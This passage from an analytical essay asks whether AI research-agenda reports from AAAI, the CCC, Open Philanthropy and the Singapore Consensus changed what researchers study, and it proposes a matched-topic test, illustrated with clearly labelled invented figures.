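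A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy assessed what they had achieved. Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. But eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which was already concerned about AI risk, and these grantees would probably have done similar work anyway. Some of the six policy projects might also have gone ahead without the competition.

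Open Philanthropy had become more worried that applicants would describe a project as AI safety and then "continue other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". Funders rarely publish such doubts about their own grants. The assessment is not independent, because Dewey had helped run the competition and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. Open Philanthropy says it had little confidence in its judgements of individual projects, which it had not examined in depth. The grants were small, averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to spend on one graduate student.

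As with the biodiversity questions, an evaluator could run a better test by comparing applicants near the cut-off for funding. About eight of the eventual winners were below it when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and their later work on AI safety could be compared with that of the applicants who just missed out.

The letter may also have had an effect that did not depend on Musk's money. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at NSF, contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, partly because of the letter. Russell then argued that an NSF call for proposals should include language like that of the institute's competition. If Open Philanthropy's account is right, this is the best evidence in these episodes for the leading view, because an official responded to a statement he was free to ignore. Even so, a well-known scientist had to press the point, and only the wording of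 one call changed. Open Philanthropy suspected that a military programme on explainable AI was also connected, but had no specific evidence.

The 2009 and 2015 efforts differed in more than money, so comparing them doesn't show that money makes the difference. By 2015 AI was visibly improving, thousands of people had signed the letter, and researchers who had been relaxed at Asilomar had become less so. Some of the 37 teams would have taken up the subject without a competition, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged.

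### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest societies in computing, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide professionals' decisions. The code is therefore a practice statement, and researchers can test it experimentally by showing it to some people and not to others. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill did this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

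Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, such as whether to copy an employer's code onto a personal drive to work at home. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

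The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. The result was the same when McNamara and colleagues left out students who had hardly looked at the code.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, the share choosing an option would have had to differ by nearly 20 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general reminder. Participants only said what they would do. Earlier experiments in other professions had mixed results, and several found that a code reduced unethical choices.

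Still, the conditions favoured the code. The participants had the text in front of them and had just learned that their employer took it seriously, while a typical developer may never have opened it. Of the 105 professionals, only 39 knew beforehand that the ACM had a code. If reading a statement has no visible effect on a choice made minutes later, publishing one is unlikely to change a research programme that takes years, roughly as Lomas would have predicted.

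One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from a notorious case than from a list of principles. They may be right, but the study did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow news of corporate fraud may already have been more careful.

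## AI reliability and safety reports since 2025

In the summer of 2024, AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, recruited 24 experienced researchers to describe where AI research was heading. They included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the society's 2008–09 panel, and Yolanda Gil, who had led the 2019 roadmap with Selman. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) notes that Rossi announced the result at AAAI's conference the following spring, as her presidency was ending.

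### What the AAAI panel asked for

The report, *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), came out in March. Its 17 chapters range from hardware to geopolitics, and each covers some history, current trends and open challenges. Fifteen more experts helped with particular chapters. AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from corporate researchers. The panel kept the language non-technical because Rossi hoped that policymakers and funding agencies would read the report too.

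Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia chaired the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness. A factual system avoids false statements, and a trustworthy one must also be understandable, cope with small changes in its data and respect human values. Kautz mostly describes methods that developers already use. They train a model further on reliable documents or on people's ratings of its answers, have it look up sources before it answers, or check its answers against fixed rules. Only two short paragraphs cover research challenges. In them, Kautz calls factuality "far from solved", because in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions correctly on one test of simple facts. He also mentions some training methods that make models more robust.

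Karen Myers of SRI International, a research institute, chaired the chapter on evaluation and was more specific. Developers test models mainly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and Myers thinks they pay too little attention to how a finished system behaves when people use it. The chapter calls for a science of evaluation, with work on five subjects:

- monitoring systems that stay in use for a long time, especially if their behaviour changes
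- judging the safety of agents, AI systems that can take actions in the world
- making machine-learning models more transparent
- evaluating how people and AI systems work together
- weighing one aim against another, such as transparency against cost

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. The chapter presents its research challenges almost entirely as questions, more than 25 of them. Some are technical, such as what might warn people that AI systems were escaping human control, or whether anyone can formally verify that a neural network is safe. Others are about whose interests AI should serve and who is responsible when several companies supplied the parts of a system. The last question, about working with other disciplines, begins "What do the key research questions look like", so the chapter leaves open something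 a funder might have wanted it to answer.

These three chapters and those on reasoning, agents and embodied AI don't name a funder, a sum of money or an organisation that should do the work. In the survey, 58% of those who answered a question on AI ethics were concerned that AI ethics research lacked resources. The chapter cites this as support for more funding but doesn't suggest who should provide it. The 2019 roadmap did at least specify how many people a national research centre should employ.

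### Whether the topics were neglected

Kautz opens the factuality chapter by calling its subject "the single largest topic of AI research today", but a few lines later calls it only "arguably the biggest area", and gives no count of papers for either claim. If the claim is roughly right, the report could do little to increase the topic's share. For example, if factuality already took up 20% of AI research, doubling its share would require a quarter of the researchers working on other subjects to switch, whereas a topic with a 0.5% share would need only about one in 200.

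The survey seems to give Kautz only weak support. Over 75% of respondents said that factuality and trustworthiness were relevant to their own research, but people could choose which themes to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, and 79% of those said it was relevant to their work. Only 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot), and 74% of those called it at least somewhat relevant. Whatever the theme, roughly three-quarters of the people who chose it said it mattered to their research, which mostly shows that people like answering questions about their own subject. Probably only about a third of the 475 respondents answered the ethics and safety questions, since most of the percentages for them are exact fractions of 160.

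Kautz's chapter could still influence which methods researchers try. Survey respondents most wanted research on new neural network architectures, which 73% called important or very important for factuality and 77% for trustworthiness. Kautz says little about new architectures, so a funder would learn more from the survey than from his discussion. An evaluator would also have trouble deciding which papers belong to the topic, because 59% of respondents agreed that trustworthiness is ill-defined.

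Ninety per cent of respondents already spent more than 10% of their working time on evaluation, and 30% spent more than 30%. Yet 75% thought a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding AI research back, and respondents most often chose a lack of suitable methods as the biggest obstacle. So the field is short of research on how to evaluate AI systems. Counting every paper that tests a model would hide any change in the amount of that research.

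Formal reasoning, which the reasoning chapter covers, is a better candidate for a neglected subject. It guarantees that a conclusion follows from its premises. The chapter's chairs recommend more work on it and admit that it is "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI. Only 37% of respondents thought that a process needed guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning, and the chairs concluded that the successes of formal methods should be explained better. The panel was trying to change its colleagues' minds, which is what the leading view expects a statement to do. However, the chairs specialize in reasoning, so they may overrate its importance.

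### Two reports from the Computing Community Consortium

The CCC, whose roadmap had preceded the federal robotics programme, held discussions with distinguished AAAI members about what might replace today's dominant approach to AI, large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. The discussions took place during and after the conference at which Rossi announced the panel's report. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) describes six possibilities: combining neural networks with logic, chips that imitate nerve cells (neuromorphic AI), embodied AI, teams of cooperating agents, AI with social intelligence, and quantum computing.

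Jensen and colleagues required each of their six possibilities to be a bounded kind of research, so that it would be clear which projects belonged to it. Few research agendas do this, and it makes each topic's share of research much easier to measure. Some of the six were also more neglected than others. Jensen and colleagues describe neuromorphic research as fairly sparse. By contrast, AAAI's chapter on agents had already noted "an explosion of startup companies" selling AI agents in late 2024, and Jensen and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of building a team of agents. If research on cooperating agents has grown since July 2025, that is therefore almost no evidence that the CCC's report redirected research. Faster growth in neuromorphic AI would be stronger evidence.

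Unlike the AAAI chapters, the CCC's report says who should pay. Jensen and colleagues want the federal government to fund dedicated institutes for fields such as neuromorphic, quantum and embodied AI, because companies tend to concentrate on products they can sell soon. They don't say how much the government should spend. Most of them work at universities, which would receive much of the money, though that doesn't make them wrong about companies.

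The second report came from a two-day workshop on AI-written software, held near San Francisco in February 2026. *Engineering Trustworthy, Large-Scale Software Systems with AI* (Mackoul, 2026) lists the IEEE Computer Society as a co-sponsor, so a professional society had some part in it. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools produce code faster than people can check it, and that the code often works but falls short on security, speed or numerical accuracy. Of its nine recommendations, seven concern technical research, one concerns cooperation between universities and companies, and one concerns training.

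One recommendation is to develop AI models that prove their own code correct. The model would write a program and a precise specification of what it should do. Automated provers would check the program against the specification, and the model would use any failures to revise one or both until the proof succeeded. If this worked on large systems, people would no longer have to read all the code, but they would still have to check that the specification described what they wanted.

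This concern was not new in 2026. A workshop report from NITRD (2024), the US programme that coordinates federal computing research, had noted that it is hard to know how far to trust generative AI. Amazon was already offering a service that checks a model's answers with automated reasoning, according to AAAI's factuality chapter, and an Amazon researcher sat on the workshop's opening panel. The recommendation on deployment, which means installing and configuring finished software, looks more neglected. Burns and colleagues say that errors at this stage can do serious harm but that AI researchers give them less attention.

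Before the workshop, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC, 2026) had promised recommendations for researchers, federal agencies and industry. It followed the August report with an article for researchers in September, one on the federal government's role on 6 October and a brief for companies on 27 October. This is an improvement, since the outside reviewers of 2019 had complained that the CCC produced reports without planning what would happen next. In the article on the federal role, the CCC concedes that research alone can't resolve some of the problems in the report. A CCC brief on drones from September goes further. It accompanies a report with milestones for 2028 and sets out actions for funders, policymakers, industry and academia.

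Two NSF officials and one from DARPA, the American military's research agency, attended the workshop. Their presence makes a funder more likely to take up some of the nine recommendations, but it would also make it harder to attribute a later NSF programme to the report.

### Statements with governments behind them

Two other AI safety documents date from this period, but neither comes from a professional society. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which gives governments a review of the evidence on AI's risks. The report, whose second edition came out in 2026, resembles the IPCC's climate assessments more than a research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* builds on the report's first edition and sets research priorities.

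More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for global AI safety research, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a page from Singapore's AI safety institute. The institute posted its account of the outcome 12 days later. The participants came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a Singapore government article.

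Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a new edition released in July, has contributors from 13 countries, including staff of companies that build the most advanced models. It has a section on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and it arranges research priorities by policy area so officials can find the ones relevant to their jobs.

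These arrangements give the Singapore documents some advantages over AAAI's report. Researchers can plan their work around the next edition, as climate scientists do with the IPCC's reports. Some participating bodies can also do the research themselves. For example, Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart jointly tested whether agents could complete routine tasks without leaking data. Attributing that test to the Consensus would require more evidence.

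The Singapore Conference on AI may also have left neglected questions off its list because it set out to find research areas that people "broadly agreed to be valuable". A question that hardly anyone has worked on is unlikely to have broad support among 100 people, so a search for agreement will tend to favour subjects that are already popular. This is a version of Solomon's complaint about timing, and it also applies to AAAI's panel.

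### Who could act

The table lists six requests from the society and CCC reports. The last column is a judgement about who has the money, data or authority to act.

| Request | Sign of earlier attention or neglect | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| More factual AI systems (AAAI) | AAAI calls it the field's largest topic | Companies that build models |
| Monitoring AI systems over long periods of use (AAAI) | Much work on evaluation, but few suitable methods | Companies, which hold the usage data |
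| Training reviewers to judge papers' ethical effects (AAAI) | AAAI says ethics boards have rarely reviewed AI research | AAAI and other conference organisers |
| AI-written code with proofs (CCC) | Amazon already sold a related service | NSF, DARPA and companies |
| Safer deployment of AI-written software (CCC) | Burns and colleagues say it gets less attention | Companies and NSF |
| Neuromorphic AI (CCC) | Jensen and colleagues call research sparse | Federal research agencies |

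Companies could act on most of these requests, but societies have little influence over them. AAAI's list of 25 panel members and 15 contributors includes people from IBM, Microsoft, Sony, Google and Nvidia, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The two contributors from Google worked on the chapters on hardware and artificial general intelligence. The chapters on factuality, evaluation and safety had no additional contributors. The 41 people at the CCC's workshop included staff from Amazon, Microsoft and Intel, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

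Putting more company employees on panels might help a little, but an employee who agrees with a recommendation still has to persuade the people who set the budget. Burns and colleagues explain that universities are now in a weak position because companies own the most advanced models, the computers that run them and the records of how customers use them. University researchers often end up testing products after release, or leave to join the companies. Burns and colleagues say universities still lead in areas related to safety, including the social effects of AI and methods for using it to develop safer software.

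As a remedy, Burns and colleagues propose that companies and national programmes give university researchers access to computing power, and that the researchers in return work on practical problems that companies pass over. They think this would have an immediate effect. It would also make academics who study the safety of a company's models dependent on that company. Conitzer and Russell raise this problem in AAAI's chapter, where they ask whether partnerships with industry would create too large a conflict of interest.

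Public money avoids some of that conflict. NSF's AI research institutes or the national computing service for academics could take up one of these requests without a new law. Private donors can move faster, as Musk and the Future of Life Institute did in 2015. But both donors and agencies need a definite request. Their staff could turn Myers's five subjects into a call for proposals fairly easily, but to use Conitzer and Russell's questions, they would have to choose among them and write most of the call themselves.

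AAAI can also act without a funder, because it runs large conferences. Its executive director, Meredith Ellison, told Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that they receive tens of thousands of submissions. AAAI could require authors to report a few facts about how they evaluated a system, such as whether the test questions might have appeared in the training data. The animal research trials suggest that the list should be short and that someone should check the answers. Such a rule would change how academics report their work and perhaps how they do it, but companies could avoid it by publishing on their own websites.

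### Whether a slow effect is still useful

The patient safety grants and the robotics programme each began about two years after their reports. At that pace, a programme responding to AAAI's report would begin in spring 2027, and its first papers would appear later.

Some of the panel's advice will be out of date by then. Kautz's evidence on factual errors was three months old when the report came out, and companies have since replaced the models it covered several times. According to Burns and colleagues, new releases soon include abilities that academics once had to build themselves. A grant to improve a particular fact-checking method could easily run longer than the method is needed.

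Other requests should stay relevant longer. People will still need to know who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, whatever the system is made of, and to monitor systems that change while in use. But the requests that last longest also tend to be the least specific. A panel that names a method gives researchers something definite to work on for a year or two, while a broad problem can be cited for ten years, including in papers they would have written anyway. Myers's request for ways to monitor systems over long periods avoids both problems better than most because it is specific about the problem and leaves the method open.

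There is also an argument for patience. The Computing Community Consortium describes academic research as working five to ten years ahead, while industry concentrates on products. Jensen and colleagues point out that government agencies supported neural networks for decades before anyone could tell they would succeed. If something eventually replaces today's approach, a programme that starts in 2027 could be early. The argument is reasonable for neuromorphic chips but weaker for safety problems in systems people already use, where an answer in ten years may come after most of the harm.

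AI researchers can respond faster than medical researchers, though. They commonly release papers before peer review, as Rossi notes in AAAI's introduction, and a student can often change projects without new equipment or patients. If the report persuaded researchers directly, the first papers should have appeared within about a year. So 21 months after publication, enough time has passed to test the leading view, but it may still be too early to test the conditional view because grants take longer.

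So far, AAAI has described only efforts to publicize the report. In May 2026, Ellison mentioned online discussions of the chapters. That July, in *AAAI presidential panel*, Smith (2026) introduced a panel on factuality, the sixth in a video series. The videos may reach people who would never open the report. But neither the videos nor the CCC's briefs measure changes in what researchers study or funders support, so they give no reason to prefer any of the three views.

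### The case for publishing anyway

A society's report can make a subject respectable. According to Conitzer and Russell, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after their field had repeatedly promised too much, and they left the question of whether people could control very capable machines to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. In 2009 one group on AAAI's panel suggested reassuring the public about the more radical outcomes. The 2025 report has a chapter that treats loss of control as a subject for ordinary research, and a doctoral student can show it to a sceptical supervisor. British researchers kept applying for grants after seeing their topic on a James Lind Alliance list, which suggests that such encouragement can matter.

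However, the subject had already become much more respectable by March 2025. Rossi writes that ethics and safety "have become central themes in all major AI conferences". Leading academics had signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments, and a new association for safe and ethical AI had just held its first conference, attended by 700 people. A supervisor who was still sceptical might not be persuaded by a chapter from AAAI. The report would have raised the subject's standing more ten years earlier, when the student had little else to point to.

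The case that the report helps funders is somewhat stronger. Programme staff rarely have time to survey a field, and AAAI has told them, for example, that 72% of the respondents on ethics and safety favoured technical research as a way of making AI safer and 74% favoured education. Staff who already want to support formal reasoning can now quote a panel that recommends it, even if the panel was not the first to have the idea. The benefit would be a programme that starts sooner or chooses better topics, which counting papers might never detect. Asking the staff would be more informative, if it were done while they still remembered how they chose.

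### A test with matched topics

An evaluator could still find out whether these reports changed what researchers study. Before counting any papers, the evaluator would list the topics a report names and set rules for deciding which papers belong to each. Otherwise it is too easy to remember the topics that later did well. "Methods for monitoring AI systems after release" would be a much better topic than "trustworthy AI", which could describe most AI papers.

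Next, the evaluator matches each named topic with one that the report doesn't mention but that had about the same share of AI papers and was growing at the same rate. The matched topics show roughly what would have happened to the named ones without the report. The people classifying the papers should not know which topics the report named, as the evaluators of patient safety research arranged. They should also go by what each study did, not by its keywords.

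In the invented example below, the ten topics named in the report together make up 2.0% of AI papers when it comes out. The ten topics they are paired with also make up 2.0% together. Both groups have been growing by about 14% a year.

| Invented data | Share at publication | Share two years later | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named topics | 2.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 |
| Matched topics | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 |
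| Estimated effect of the report | | | +0.4 |

The matched topics kept growing at their old rate, reaching 2.6%. The named topics gained one percentage point, but 0.6 points of that would probably have occurred without the report, leaving an estimated effect of 0.4 points. If the field published 50,000 papers in the final year, that effect would amount to 200 papers. Attributing the named topics' entire gain to the report would give 500.

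Ten pairs would give a very uncertain answer, because topics speed up and slow down for many reasons and even well-matched ones diverge. If the gaps that opened within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, the plausible range for the total effect would be about zero to 0.8 points. Dividing the same research into 40 narrower topics, with proportionally smaller gaps, would narrow the range to 0.2 to 0.6 points, provided the topics varied independently. The AAAI report has 17 chapters with several challenges in each, so 40 topics should be possible.

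The comparison would exaggerate the report's effect if the report drew researchers away from the matched topics. Suppose both groups would have reached 2.7% without the report. Then the named topics gained only 0.3 points from it, and the other 0.1 points in the estimate come from the matched topics' decline. Choosing matched topics from more distant parts of AI reduces this problem but makes them less similar to the named topics in other ways.

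To tell the three views apart, the evaluator would also record when a funder, company or conference adopted a topic named in a report. They would then check whether the gap between named and matched topics appeared without adoption, only after it, or not at all. They would also need to compare the adopted topics with topics that received similar funding but weren't in any report.

The effects of individual reports would be harder to separate because AAAI's report, the first Singapore Consensus and the CCC's report on six futures came out within five months of each other in 2025. For topics that reports share, such as evaluation in the first two, a researcher could estimate only the combined effect. Topics that appear in only one report, such as neuromorphic AI in the CCC's, would be more useful for estimating that report's effect.

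AAAI could make the test much stronger because its report isn't finished. Ellison said in May 2026 that some chapters were still unwritten and that the society planned to add them. Topics that AAAI considers important but hasn't yet covered would be better comparisons than any an outsider could choose, since the same people picked both the covered and uncovered topics. AAAI would only need to publish the full list of planned chapters before writing the next one, and ideally write them in random order.
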